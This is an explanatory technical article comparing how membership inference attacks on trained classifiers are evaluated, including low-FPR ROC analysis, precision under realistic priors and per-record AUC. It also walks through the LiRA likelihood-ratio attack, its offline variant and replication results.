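Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues (2020) had found the same problem on other data in *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions*. They trained small neural networks on 10,000 records each and tested the LOSS attack with as many non-members. On Purchase-100X, an enlarged version of the shopping data with 100 purchase styles, an average of 959 of the 10,000 non-members had a loss of exactly zero. No loss can be lower than that, so any threshold that flags members also flags these non-members, and the FPR cannot fall below about 10%. This minimum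 differed greatly between datasets.

| Dataset | Test accuracy of the model | Lowest FPR available to the LOSS attack |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (images) | 18% | 0.01% |
| Texas-100 (hospital stays) | 53% | 3% |
| Purchase-100X (shopping histories) | 71% | 10% |
| RCV1X (news articles) | 84% | 33% |

The order of the four datasets fits the explanation that the better a model does on new records, the more non-members have a loss near zero, and the harder it is to identify members by their low loss. The datasets differ in many other ways, though, so they don't prove a trend. Even on the CIFAR-100 model, which did poorly on new records, only 65% of the records that the attack flagged were members when the attacker aimed for an FPR of 1%.

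Jayaraman and colleagues avoided the floor by ignoring the lowest losses. Their Merlin attack adds a little random noise to the record 100 times and counts how often the loss rises, on the assumption that training leaves members near a local minimum of the loss. Their Morgan attack combines this count with two limits on the loss. On Purchase-100X, it labelled a record as a member if the loss rose in at least 88% of the trials and the original loss lay between 0.000034 and 0.0006. With equal numbers of members and non-members, 98% of the records it flagged were members, compared with 73% for the LOSS attack at its best threshold. But it found only about 0.1% of the members, much like Carlini and colleagues' hypothetical first attacker. The approach may not work on better models, since Merlin's TPR at an FPR of 0.1% was 0.0% on both Carlini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model and their CIFAR-100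 model.

### The left edge of the ROC curve

Carlini and colleagues ran a range of published attacks on the same models and ranked them both ways. Here are some of their CIFAR-10 results, including those for their own attack, LiRA.

| Attack | Balanced accuracy | TPR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| LOSS attack | 59.4% | 0.0% |
| Shokri and colleagues' attack | 59.6% | 0.3% |
| Song and Mittal's attack | 59.5% | 0.1% |
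| Long and colleagues' attack | 53.5% | 2.2% |
| LiRA | 63.8% | 8.4% |

The attack by Yunhui Long and colleagues has the lowest balanced accuracy of the five, but at a low false-positive rate it beats all but LiRA. It tests only the 10% of records least like any other and makes no confident guess about the rest, which guarantees a poor average accuracy.

Two attacks can have almost the same AUC and still differ greatly at low false-positive rates. *ImpMIA* (2025) compares a new attack with an existing one, GradNorm, on CIFAR-10. Both have an AUC of about 0.81, but at an FPR of 0.01% the new attack identifies 2.76% of members and GradNorm identifies 0.11%. The AUC barely reflects this difference because it weights all FPRs equally. The range from 0 to 0.1% is a thousandth of the horizontal axis, so it can contribute at most 0.001 to the area. More than half of the area usually comes from FPRs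 above 50%, where an attack wrongly labels most non-members as members.

An ordinary ROC plot also hides the results at low FPRs. If the horizontal axis is ten centimeters long, everything below an FPR of 0.1% fits into a tenth of a millimeter. Carlini and colleagues therefore draw both axes on a logarithmic scale, so the range from 0.001% to 0.01% gets as much room as the range from 10% to 100%. Random guessing is still a straight diagonal. They ask researchers to publish this full curve and to quote the TPR at one low FPR, such as 0.1% or 0.001%, only as a summary for quick comparisons. Earlier papers reported precision and recall figures that corresponded to FPRs between 3% and 40%, which Carlini and colleagues consider too high to matter in practice.

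*LeakBoost* (2026) reports a partial AUC, which covers only the low-FPR region, along with the TPR at a low FPR and the full AUC for comparison with older work. The partial AUC depends less on the exact FPR chosen than the TPR at a single point does, though the researcher still has to decide where the region ends.

### How many of the accusations are right?

The required FPR depends on how many non-members the attacker tests. Suppose an attacker has a list of one million people, 10,000 of whom were in the training set. The membership prior, the share of members among the people tested, is then 1%. The first row of the table below shows an attack with a balanced accuracy of 60%. The other two rows use rates that Carlini and colleagues measured for LiRA on CIFAR-10.

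| TPR | FPR | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 6,000 | 396,000 | 1.5% |
| 8.4% | 0.1% | 840 | 990 | 46% |
| 2.2% | 0.001% | 220 | about 10 | 96% |

The first attack finds by far the most members, but it also flags 396,000 non-members, so someone it flags is only slightly more likely to be a member than someone picked at random. The last attack misses almost 98% of the members, but nearly everyone it flags was in the training set.

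With p for the membership prior, the general formula is:

precision = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

The formula is easier to use with odds. The odds that a flagged person is a member equal the odds before the attack multiplied by TPR/FPR. In the example, the initial odds are 1 to 99, and the three attacks multiply them by 1.5, 84 and 2,200. A higher ratio makes an accusation more believable, and an attack can increase the ratio much more by lowering the FPR than by raising the TPR, since the TPR cannot exceed 100% while the FPR can keep shrinking.

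No fixed FPR is low enough for every case. If the employer in the hospital example thinks one employee in 1,000 is in the HIV dataset, the third attack's precision drops from 96% to 69%.

### The case for reporting precision

Carlini and colleagues prefer TPR and FPR to precision because the two rates do not depend on the prior. Precision can be calculated from TPR and FPR once the prior in a particular case is known, but a precision figure alone is not enough to recover both rates.

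Jayaraman and colleagues argued for measuring precision, which they call positive predictive value, before Carlini and colleagues published their paper. They objected that almost all earlier tests used equal numbers of members and non-members. They give the example of an epidemic, where the training set might be the patients with symptoms whom a hospital admitted, and the non-members everyone else in the city. They also criticised the measure that Yeom and colleagues had used, TPR minus FPR, which is balanced accuracy on a different scale. An attack with a TPR of 99% and an FPR of 1% scores 0.98 out of 1, but if there are 100 non-members for every member, only about half of the people it flags are members.

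They tested the effect by changing the number of non-members while keeping the training set at 10,000 records. The attacker used the thresholds that worked best on a shadow model. The table gives the highest average precision each attack reached on Purchase-100X, along with the precision of guessing.

| Non-members per member | Guessing | LOSS attack | Morgan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 73% | 98% |
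| 2 | 33% | 58% | 99% |
| 10 | 9% | 21% | 98% |

With equal numbers, the LOSS attack's best precision came at a TPR of about 95% and an FPR of about 35%. Its balanced accuracy was 80%, far higher than on Carlini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model, and the difference between the two rates hardly changed as the proportion of non-members grew. But with ten non-members for each member, four out of five of the attack's membership claims were wrong. On the news articles, its precision fell to 12%, barely better than guessing.

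An attack can reach high precision by flagging very few records. Morgan's 98% precision comes from identifying roughly ten members out of 10,000, and such small counts vary from run to run. At ten non-members per member, Merlin's average precision was 70%, with a spread of 14 points either way over five runs. Precision should therefore be reported with the TPR, so that readers can tell how many people the attack exposes.

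Jebreel and colleagues also say that a TPR at a low FPR, reported alone, does not account for how rare members usually are. They accept an attack as reliable only if its precision is at least 95% at a prior of 10%. By the formula above, this requires the TPR to be at least 171 times the FPR. At LiRA's CIFAR-10 rates, the precision at that prior would be 90% for an FPR of 0.1% and 99.6% for an FPR of 0.001%, so the attack would pass their test only at the lower FPR.

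The arguments for reporting error rates and for reporting precision are largely compatible. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) accepts that a skewed prior, the share of tested examples that are members, leaves the ROC curve unchanged, but it also warns that assuming a prior of 50% can misrepresent the risk. The true-positive and false-positive rates are better to measure because they depend on the attack and the model. A victim or a court would care about precision, the share of examples flagged as members that really are members, so a paper that claims a real threat should also report precision for a prior that fits the threat.

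### Where averages still help

A low FPR matters when wrongly identifying a record as training data is the more serious error. In *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) consider balanced accuracy reasonable when both kinds of error are about equally serious. When the aim is to expose individuals, for example in medical or financial data, they use the TPR at an FPR of 0.1%.

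For a copyright owner searching a suspect model for protected works, or a developer who wants to remove unauthorized records from a training collection, however, missing a member is worse than checking a few extra candidates. For this case, Chen and colleagues fix the false-negative rate, the share of members that the attack misses, at a level such as 0.1%, and measure how many non-members the attack can rule out. The LOSS attack is useful here because its one strength is recognizing non-members by their high loss.

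Average scores can also reveal overfitting, but the gap between the classifier's training and test accuracy is a simpler check. In the slides for a talk on their paper, Carlini and colleagues called attack accuracy "a next-to-meaningless number" that this gap almost completely predicts. A developer who already knows the gap learns little more from the attack's average accuracy.

In *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, Knolle and colleagues argue that even the TPR at an FPR of 0.01% can mislead if researchers pool all the records. A TPR of 4% could mean that every patient faces a small risk or that a few patients face a very high one. In *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation*, Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) cite an experiment by Aerni and colleagues in which the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% averaged 4% but reached 99.9% for single records. The TPR at a low FPR,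 measured over all records, can therefore show that an attack exposes somebody, but not how reliably it exposes a particular person.

Knolle and colleagues instead calculate a separate AUC for each record. They train 200 target models on random halves of the patients, so that about 100 have seen a given record and 100 have not. From each model they take the confidence p on the record, rescaled as log(p/(1 − p)) to make the values roughly bell-shaped. If μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of these values in each group, the record's AUC is:

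AUC = Φ((μ_in − μ_out) / √(σ_in² + σ_out²))

Here Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The result is the probability that a model trained on the record gives it a higher confidence than a model that was not. Suppose the rescaled confidence on a patient's record averages 5 in models trained on it and 2 in models that were not, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. The AUC is then Φ(3/√2), or 0.98. For a patient whose averages are 2.1 and 2, the AUC is 0.53.

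The main objection of Carlini and colleagues does not apply to this use of the AUC, because the average is over models, not people. A patient at high risk keeps a high score no matter how many other patients are safe. The measure is also practical to estimate. With 100 models that were not trained on the record, the smallest FPR above zero that a researcher can count directly is 1%, whereas the formula needs only two means and two standard deviations, and its standard error was small for all the records that Knolle and colleagues tested. *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model* (2026) uses the measure for 1,014 rows of maternal health data, with a lower confidence limit for each row.

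The other objection, that the AUC includes high error rates, still applies to a single record. For the patient with an AUC of 0.98, the same bell curves imply a TPR of about 46% at an FPR of 0.1%, and only about 10% at 0.001%. Whether that is enough to identify the patient again depends on the prior. Jälkö and colleagues also warn that the formula can be biased if the real values don't follow bell curves. The lowest error rates depend on the far tails, where a few hundred models provide the least evidence about the shape.

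## How does the likelihood ratio attack work?

The LOSS attack compares every record's loss with the same threshold, although some records are much harder to predict than others. Suppose the hospital's model gives the correct length of stay a confidence of 0.998 for two patients, so both have a loss of 0.002. The first is a typical patient. A model that never trained on this patient's record would usually be even more confident, at about 0.9994, so the low loss is not evidence of membership. The second patient has unusual blood values, and a model that never trained on the record would usually reach only 0.88, so a loss of 0.002 suggests that the record was in the training set.

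To use this difference, an attacker has to estimate what the loss would have been if the model had been trained without the record. LiRA does this with shadow models, as several earlier attacks did, and Carlini and colleagues built it largely from those attacks' ideas.

### A threshold for each record

Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019), in *White-box vs Black-box*, derived a separate threshold for each record from an assumption about training. Training is partly random, for example in the order of the batches, so the same data can produce many different models. They assumed that the probability of getting a particular model is proportional to exp(−L/T), where L is the model's total loss on its training set and T is a constant that measures how random the training is.

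Adding a record z to the training set then multiplies the probability of each model θ by exp(−ℓ(θ, z)/T), where ℓ(θ, z) is that model's loss on the record. A constant rescales the results so that they still add up to one. If the other training records stay the same, the logarithm of the ratio between the model's probability with the record and its probability without it is:

(τ(z) − ℓ(θ, z)) / T, where τ(z) = −T log E[exp(−ℓ(θ′, z)/T)]

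E is an average over models θ′ that were not trained on the record. The evidence for membership is therefore the distance between the record's loss and a threshold τ(z) that differs for each record.

The threshold is a kind of average that gives low losses more weight than high ones. For example, if T = 1 and two models that did not train on the record have losses of 0.1 and 3 on it, the threshold is 0.74, while the plain average is 1.55. If some models predict a record well without having trained on it, the record's threshold is low, and only a very low loss counts as evidence of membership.

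The target model's weights enter this formula only through the loss, so Sablayrolles and colleagues concluded that, under their assumptions, white-box access gives an attacker no advantage over seeing only the loss. Carlini and colleagues later saw something similar in practice. Adding a white-box signal, the size of the model's gradient on the record, raised their attack's AUC but not its TPR at low false-positive rates.

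Nobody can compute τ(z) exactly for a neural network, so Sablayrolles and colleagues estimated it for CIFAR-10 with 30 shadow models. Each was trained on 15,000 images from a pool of 30,000, so about half the models had trained on any given image. For each image they chose the threshold that best separated its losses in the two groups, which Carlini and colleagues describe as roughly the midpoint between the two average losses. This raised the attack's accuracy only from 77.1% with a single threshold to 77.6%, even though the test slightly favored the per-image thresholds. The estimated thresholds all lay close to one central value, so they changed few decisions. Sablayrolles and colleagues used only the single threshold in their next experiment, on the 1.2 million photographs in ImageNet.

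Balanced accuracy did not show the benefit of using a separate threshold for each image. When Carlini and colleagues tested this on their CIFAR-10 models, it lowered balanced accuracy from 59.4% to 56.3%. But at an FPR of 0.1%, it identified 1.7% of the members, while the LOSS attack identified none.

### Subtracting the difficulty

The attack in *On the Importance of Difficulty Calibration in Membership Inference Attacks* (Watson, Guo and colleagues, 2021) needs only OUT models. It subtracts the average score that OUT models give a record from the target model's score. With the negative loss as the score, a record whose loss is 0.02 on the target and 0.90 on average in the OUT models gets a calibrated score of 0.88. A record with losses of 0.02 and 0.03 gets 0.01. The average OUT loss is a simpler substitute for τ(z) and is never lower than τ(z).

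A crude version of the method shows why it reduces false positives without improving balanced accuracy. Watson and colleagues take the rule that labels a record a member whenever the target model classifies it correctly, and add the condition that a shadow model must misclassify it. Suppose that the two models make exactly the same mistakes on non-members, and that the shadow model also misclassifies every member that the target misclassifies. The new rule then flags no non-members, and flags only those members that the target classifies correctly because it trained on them. For a model with 100% training accuracy and 90% test accuracy, the TPR falls from 100% to 10% and the FPR falls from 90% to 0%, so the balanced accuracy stays at 55%.

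Real target and shadow models do not always agree on non-members. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the target was often right and the shadow model wrong on about 8% to 12% of non-members, and the rule wrongly flags all of these as members.

The version with graded scores did better. Using a single shadow model in most experiments, Watson and colleagues raised the AUC of the loss-based attack on CIFAR-10 from 0.68 to 0.73. At low false-positive rates, the original attack was no better than guessing, while the calibrated one was clearly better. Using ten shadow models instead of one raised the AUC by up to 0.05. But on CIFAR-100 the AUC fell from 0.91 to 0.90, and on CIFAR-10 the attack's accuracy fell from 71% to 66%, although Watson and colleagues claim that calibration does not reduce accuracy.

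They also tried a shortcut for attackers who have the target's weights. Instead of training a shadow model from scratch, the attacker continues to train the target on other data until it starts to forget its original training records. The difference between a record's loss before and after this extra training serves as the calibrated score. This takes less computation, but on most datasets it improved the attack less than training shadow models did.

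*Is Difficulty Calibration All We Need?* (2024) reports that subtraction greatly raises the scores of some non-members whose original losses were medium or large. Consider a very hard record with an average loss of 4 in OUT models. If its loss on the target is 2, its calibrated score is 2, which is higher than any record with an average loss below 2 can reach. But a loss of 2 means that the target gave the true class a probability of only 0.14, which would be strange for a record it had trained on. An attacker can avoid this mistake by also estimating what the loss looks like for members, or by accounting for how much the loss varies from model to model.

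### Testing against the whole distribution

The attack in *Understanding Membership Inferences on Well-Generalized Learning Models* tests only a few records. The attacker first looks for outliers, describing each record by the values it produces in the inner layers of models trained on the attacker's own data. For each outlier, the attacker trains shadow models without it, collects their confidences on it, and checks how likely the target model's confidence would be if it came from the same distribution. If that probability is below 0.01, the attacker labels the record a member.

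This procedure selected five people from a dataset of cancer patients and thirteen from the Adult census data. The attack's precision was 89% for the patients and 74% for the people in the census, but it succeeded against only 3% and 5% of the models, respectively. Long and colleagues also found that an attacker does not always need to query the record itself. For one person in the census data, the direct attack failed on every model. They still inferred this person's membership with 100% precision in about 15% of the models by querying related records whose outputs shift when the person is in the training set.

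*Enhanced Membership Inference Attacks against Machine Learning Models* (Ye, Maddi and colleagues, 2021) describes a sequence of attacks that differ only in which non-member losses the attacker collects. In each, the attacker chooses an acceptable FPR, say 5%, and sets the threshold so that 5% of the collected losses lie below it. The last column below gives the share of 500 members that each attack found at an FPR of about 5%, on a model trained on the shopping histories with 100 purchase styles.

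| Attack | Threshold depends on | Losses that set the threshold | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack-S | the class | random records of that class, on shadow models | 6.6% |
| Attack-P | the target model | random records, on the target itself | 6.6% |
| Attack-R | the record | the record itself, on OUT models | 20.4% |
| Attack-D | the record and the target model | the record itself, on imitations of the target | 18.0% |
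| Attack-L | the record and all other training data | the record itself, on models trained on all the other training data | 81.6% |

For Attack-D, the attacker labels fresh records with the target's output probabilities and trains new models on them. These models resemble the target but have not trained on the record being tested. Attack-L is an idealized attack that few outsiders could carry out, because it requires every other record in the training set. It does so much better because a record's loss depends partly on the other training records, and Attack-L removes that source of variation.

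On the same data, with 999 shadow models, Attack-R found more than ten times as many members at low false-positive rates as the two attacks whose thresholds do not depend on the individual record. Attack-D had the highest AUC, but Attack-R was slightly better at the lowest false-positive rates.

Attack-R sets its threshold from the losses it has observed, so the lowest FPR it can reach with N OUT models is 1/N. An FPR of 0.1% requires 1,000 models, and 0.001% requires 100,000. Carlini and colleagues need six minutes to train a CIFAR-10 model, so training 100,000 one after another would take more than a year.

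Ye and colleagues reach lower false-positive rates by interpolating between the observed losses. Long and colleagues fit a smooth curve to the losses, but Carlini and colleagues argue that such curves easily overfit and are inaccurate outside the range of the data. LiRA replaces both methods with an assumption about the shape of the distribution.

### The likelihood ratio

Carlini and colleagues start with two collections of models, those that training could produce on datasets with the record and those it could produce on datasets without it. The attacker must decide which collection the target model came from.

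The Neyman-Pearson lemma, a result in statistics from 1933, identifies the best way to make such a decision. The attacker computes the likelihood ratio

Λ = p(target | trained with the record) / p(target | trained without the record)

and answers "member" if Λ is above a threshold. At the same FPR, no other test has a higher TPR.

Suppose the attacker must keep the FPR at or below a fixed limit. Each possible target model on which the attacker answers "member" adds to the FPR in proportion to the model's probability without the record, and to the TPR in proportion to its probability with the record. The attacker gets the highest TPR by answering "member" first on the models with the highest ratio of the probability with the record to the probability without it, and stopping when the FPR reaches the limit.

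For a network with millions of weights, nobody can compute these probabilities. Carlini and colleagues therefore replace the model with a single number, its loss on the record, and ask how probable that loss is among IN models and among OUT models. The lemma still applies, but it now guarantees only the best test among those that use this loss alone. It also requires the true loss distributions, which the attacker can only estimate.

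To make the estimates, the attacker trains shadow models with and without the record and assumes that the values from each group follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. The attacker then needs to estimate only four numbers per record, a mean and a variance for each group. Because the curve extends beyond the observed values, an attacker with 128 OUT models can compute a threshold for an FPR of 0.1%, which Attack-R could not do without interpolating. The threshold will be wrong if the real values do not follow a bell curve that far out.

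### Why the attack does not use the loss directly

Carlini and colleagues use the logit-scaled confidence, φ = log(p/(1 − p)), which can take any value and which they found roughly follows a bell curve. The confidence p and the loss do not, because p lies between 0 and 1 and piles up near the ends of that range, and the loss of most training records is close to zero.

| Confidence | Loss | Logit-scaled confidence |
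|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 2.2 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 4.6 |
| 0.999 | 0.0010 | 6.9 |
| 0.9999 | 0.0001 | 9.2 |

The loss is nearly the same in the last three rows, although raising the probability of the correct class from 0.99 to 0.9999 makes the total probability of the wrong classes 100 times smaller. The logit increases by about 2.3 with each additional nine.

How the attacker's computer evaluates the formula matters too. The obvious way is to subtract log(1 − p) from log p. But in ordinary single-precision arithmetic a confidence of 0.99999999 rounds to exactly 1, so 1 − p becomes zero, which has no logarithm. Adding a tiny constant avoids the error, but then all such records get the same value. The stable version adds up the probabilities of the wrong classes instead:

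φ = log p_y − log Σ p_i, where the sum runs over every class except the true class y

For the employee in the hospital example, this gives log 0.92 − log(0.05 + 0.03) = 2.44. The two formulas are mathematically the same, but a computer can store a very small number much more accurately than a number very close to 1. The stable version requires the model's probabilities for every class, so an attacker who sees only one class's probability cannot use it.

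If a model also returns the raw scores from which it computes the probabilities, Carlini and colleagues recommend subtracting the highest score among the wrong classes from the score of the true class, which works about as well and is numerically simpler. They compared several such quantities and found that the attack's AUC stayed between 68% and 72%, while its TPR at low false-positive rates differed by orders of magnitude.

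### The attack step by step

The online version of LiRA goes as follows:

1. The attacker draws random datasets from the population and trains shadow models on them, half with the record and half without it.
2. The attacker queries every shadow model with the record and computes the logit-scaled confidence.
3. The attacker computes the mean and variance of these values, separately for the IN models and the OUT models.
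4. The attacker queries the target model with the record and computes its logit-scaled confidence φ.
5. The attacker divides the height of the IN bell curve at φ by the height of the OUT bell curve at φ. If this ratio is above the threshold, the answer is "member".

When both curves have the same standard deviation σ, the logarithm of the ratio is:

log Λ = [(φ − μ_out)² − (φ − μ_in)²] / 2σ²

A confidence of 0.998 corresponds to φ = 6.2. Suppose the OUT models average 2 and the IN models average 6 for the patient with odd blood values, with a standard deviation of 1.5 in both groups. The target model's value is then 2.8 standard deviations above the OUT mean and only 0.13 above the IN mean. The log likelihood ratio is (2.8² − 0.13²)/2 = 3.9, so the likelihood ratio is about 50. If the attacker thought beforehand that 1% of the candidates were members, the odds that this patient is a member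 rise from 1:99 to 50:99, a probability of about 34%.

For the typical patient, suppose the OUT models average 7.5 and the IN models average 8, again with a standard deviation of 1.5. The target's 6.2 is slightly further from the IN average than from the OUT average, so the ratio is about 0.7, which is weak evidence against membership.

The table adds a third, erratic patient. This patient has the same averages as the unusual one, but the standard deviation is 4 because the models disagree widely about the record. All three patients have a φ of 6.2 and a loss of 0.002.

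| Patient | OUT mean | IN mean | Standard deviation | φ minus OUT mean | φ minus midpoint | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual | 2 | 6 | 1.5 | 4.2 | 2.2 | 50 |
| Typical | 7.5 | 8 | 1.5 | −1.3 | −1.55 | 0.7 |
| Erratic | 2 | 6 | 4 | 4.2 | 2.2 | 1.7 |

Watson and colleagues subtract the OUT mean, and Sablayrolles and colleagues subtract roughly the midpoint. Both methods separate the typical patient from the other two, but neither can separate the unusual patient from the erratic one. The likelihood ratio can, because models that never trained on the erratic patient's record still reach 6.2 fairly often. Since the ratio measures the strength of the evidence on the same scale for everyone, the attacker can again use a single threshold for all records.

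### The offline version

In the online version, the attacker has to train new shadow models after learning which record to attack. An attacker with many targets can use one set of shadow models for all of them by training each model on a random half of the targets, so that each target is in the training data of half the models.

Ye and colleagues give a much higher estimate of the compute LiRA needs. They count a separate set of IN models for every record, so by their count attacking k records takes (k + 1)/2 times as much compute as with Attack-R. That is right if the records arrive one at a time, but not if the attacker has them all at the start.

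For records that turn up later, Carlini and colleagues propose an offline version that uses only OUT models, trained in advance. Without IN models there is no ratio to compute. Instead, the attacker computes the probability that a model that never trained on the record would be at least as confident as the target:

p-value = Pr[Z > φ], where Z follows the OUT bell curve

The unusual patient's value is 2.8 standard deviations above the OUT mean, so the p-value is 0.0026. The attack flags this patient at an FPR of 1% but not at 0.1%. The p-value is 0.15 for the erratic patient and 0.81 for the typical one, so the attack flags neither at either rate.

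The offline version loses some power because it allows the same false-positive rate for every record. At an FPR of 0.1%, it flags the unusual patient if φ is above 6.6 and the typical patient if φ is above 12.1. At these thresholds, the likelihood ratio is about 110 for the unusual patient and less than 3 for the typical one. The online attack would hardly ever flag the typical patient, and its false positives would instead fall on people for whom the model's output is better evidence of membership.

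On the other hand, the offline attacker knows what threshold to use. Ye and colleagues criticize LiRA's evaluation because it tries every threshold on the target and reports the TPR at the desired FPR, whereas a real attacker has to pick a threshold in advance. The offline p-value is an estimate of the FPR, so an attacker who wants an FPR of 0.1% can flag everything below 0.001. The online ratio doesn't directly estimate the FPR, so the attacker would have to find a threshold by testing the attack on shadow models.

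### Querying several versions of the record

Developers usually train image classifiers on altered copies of each image as well as on the original. Carlini and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 models on images that were randomly flipped horizontally and shifted by up to four pixels in each direction. That makes 2 × 9 × 9 = 162 versions of each image, and training lowers the loss on all of them. The attacker can therefore query several versions and fit a bell curve with one dimension per version.

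| Versions queried | TPR at 0.1% FPR | TPR at 0.001% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| 2 (original and mirror image) | 7.5% | 1.8% |
| 18 | 8.4% | 2.2% |
| 162 | 8.4% | 2.2% |

Most of the gain comes from querying the mirror image, and using more than 18 queries adds nothing. Querying many noisy copies of a record, as the Merlin attack does, did not help on the same models, perhaps because they had trained on flipped and shifted images but not noisy ones.

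The fitted curve treats the versions as independent, but they are not, since an image shifted by one pixel is almost the same image. The combined ratio therefore probably overstates the evidence, and an attacker should not read it as literal odds, though it can still rank the records well.

### How much better it is

Carlini and colleagues trained 256 shadow models each for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using a random half of the images for each model. Every image was in the training data of 128 models and absent from the other 128. The target models also trained on half the images, so their training sets overlapped with those of the shadow models. All the models classified their training data perfectly, and their test accuracy was 90% on CIFAR-10 and 60% on CIFAR-100. The researchers ran each experiment ten times.

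| Attack | CIFAR-10, 0.1% FPR | CIFAR-100, 0.1% FPR | CIFAR-10, 0.001% FPR | CIFAR-100, 0.001% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOSS attack | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Watson and colleagues | 1.3% | 5.4% | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| Sablayrolles and colleagues | 1.7% | 7.4% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Long and colleagues | 2.2% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LiRA (online) | 8.4% | 27.6% | 2.2% | 11.2% |

On CIFAR-10, with 25,000 members and 25,000 non-members, LiRA at an FPR of 0.1% flags about 2,100 of the members and about 25 of the non-members as members.

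Carlini and colleagues summarize the improvement as a factor of ten at low false-positive rates, but the size of the improvement depends on the rate. At 0.1%, LiRA finds about four times as many members as the best earlier attack in the table. At 0.001%, it finds about twelve times as many on CIFAR-100 and about twenty times as many on CIFAR-10. The advantage can be much smaller outside image classification. On a small language model trained on Wikipedia text, LiRA found 1.4% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 1.1% for the method of Watson and colleagues.

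With the same number of shadow models, the offline version did almost as well as the online version, with a TPR at most a fifth lower at an FPR of 0.1%.

### Which part does the work?

Carlini and colleagues started with the LOSS attack and added LiRA's components one at a time to find out where the improvement comes from. The table gives the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% after each step.

| Components | Online, CIFAR-10 | Online, CIFAR-100 | Offline, CIFAR-10 | Offline, CIFAR-100 |
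|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOSS attack | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| + a threshold for each record | 1.7% | 7.4% | 1.3% | 5.2% |
| + logit scaling | 1.9% | 2.8% | 4.7% | 14.7% |
| + bell curves | 5.6% | 24.1% | 4.7% | 18.9% |
| + queries on several versions | 8.4% | 27.6% | 7.1% | 22.3% |

Logit scaling and extra queries do little without a separate threshold for each record. Adding both to the LOSS attack, with a single threshold for all images, raised its true-positive rate to only 0.1% at a 0.1% false-positive rate, the same as guessing.

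How much the other components add depends on which ones the attack already uses. In the offline attack on CIFAR-10, logit scaling more than triples the TPR and the bell curves add nothing. In the online attack, logit scaling alone does little on CIFAR-10 and lowers the TPR from 7.4% to 2.8% on CIFAR-100 and from 14.9% to 8.4% on the Texas hospital data. Adding the bell curves then raises it to 24.1% on CIFAR-100 and 33.2% on the Texas data. Fitting bell curves without logit scaling often makes the attack worse too, so an attacker needs both.

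### How many shadow models it takes

The online attack on CIFAR-10 improves only slowly beyond 64 shadow models, and it gets worse quickly with fewer, mainly because the variance becomes hard to estimate. With eight OUT models, an estimated standard deviation is typically off by about a quarter. If the attacker's estimate for the unusual patient were 1.1 instead of 1.5, the offline p-value would be 0.00007 instead of 0.0026, and a patient who should not be flagged at an FPR of 0.1% would look like a near-certain member.

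When only a few shadow models are available, Carlini and colleagues still estimate the two means separately for each record, but use one IN variance and one OUT variance for all records. With this change, an attack using 16 shadow models performs nearly as well as the full attack. With many models, separate variances work better because they help distinguish an unusual record from an erratic one. With 1,024 models, the TPR at an FPR of 0.1% was 8.4% with separate variances and 7.9% with shared ones.

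Ye and colleagues compared their attacks with LiRA on CIFAR-10, using only 29 models for each attack. Their Attack-R had a higher AUC than either version of LiRA and a similar TPR at low false-positive rates, as one would expect with so few models.

*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) replicated the attack with 256 shadow models, broadly confirming the online results but casting doubt on the offline ones. The target models followed the original training recipe, and each of the 256 models served as the target in turn. At an FPR of 0.1%, the online attack found 10.3% of members on CIFAR-10 and 15.8% on CIFAR-100, which is somewhat more and considerably less, respectively, than in the original paper. The offline attack found only 3.3% and 6.0%, less than half as many as the online attack. Using a shared variance raised the offline result to 4.5%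 on CIFAR-10 but lowered it to 3.9% on CIFAR-100. Differences in the networks may explain part of the discrepancy with the original paper, but an auditor who uses the offline version to save computation may lose much more than a fifth of the TPR.

The same paper still uses LiRA as its benchmark, on the grounds that no newer attack beats it at very low false-positive rates when the attacker can train more than 128 shadow models. It cites a comparison at a false-positive rate of 0.1% in which LiRA found substantially more vulnerable records than Attack-R or RMIA, including nearly all of the records those two attacks found. With fewer shadow models, these newer attacks can find more members than LiRA does.

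## What if the attacker knows less about the model or its data?

Carlini and colleagues ran their main LiRA experiments under conditions that favored the attacker. The shadow models' training sets overlapped with the target's, and the attacker knew the exact training recipe and saw a probability for every class. The employer in the hospital example would have much less information, perhaps some records from another hospital and a guess at the type of network.

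### Different data

Carlini and colleagues tested the effect of the data on CINIC-10, a collection that combines CIFAR-10 with 210,000 photographs of the same ten kinds of object from ImageNet. They trained a target model and 128 OUT models on 50,000 images each, and chose the shadow models' images in three ways:

- from the whole collection, so that the shadow models' training sets could overlap with the target's
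- from the collection without the target's training images
- from the ImageNet photographs only, with a target trained on CIFAR-10

Removing the overlap made no difference to the attack. Switching to ImageNet photographs lowered the TPR at low false-positive rates but raised the AUC considerably. Carlini and colleagues do not explain the higher AUC.

The lower TPR is less surprising. A target trained on CIFAR-10 is probably more confident on any CIFAR-10 image, member or not, than models trained only on ImageNet photographs. Some non-members then look like members, and even a few of these greatly lower the TPR when almost no false positives are allowed. The shift in this test was also mild, since both sources show the same ten kinds of object.

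### A different training recipe

Carlini and colleagues also varied the target's network, optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) and data augmentation, and tested attackers who guessed each one wrong. They used 64 shadow models per attack and compared the TPR at an FPR of 0.1%.

The attack worked best when the shadow models had the same architecture as the target, but a similar network, such as one of half the width, did almost as well. Matching the target's optimizer hardly mattered. Matching its data augmentation mattered most, probably because LiRA uses the attacker's guess of the augmentation both to train the shadow models and to choose which versions of the image to query.

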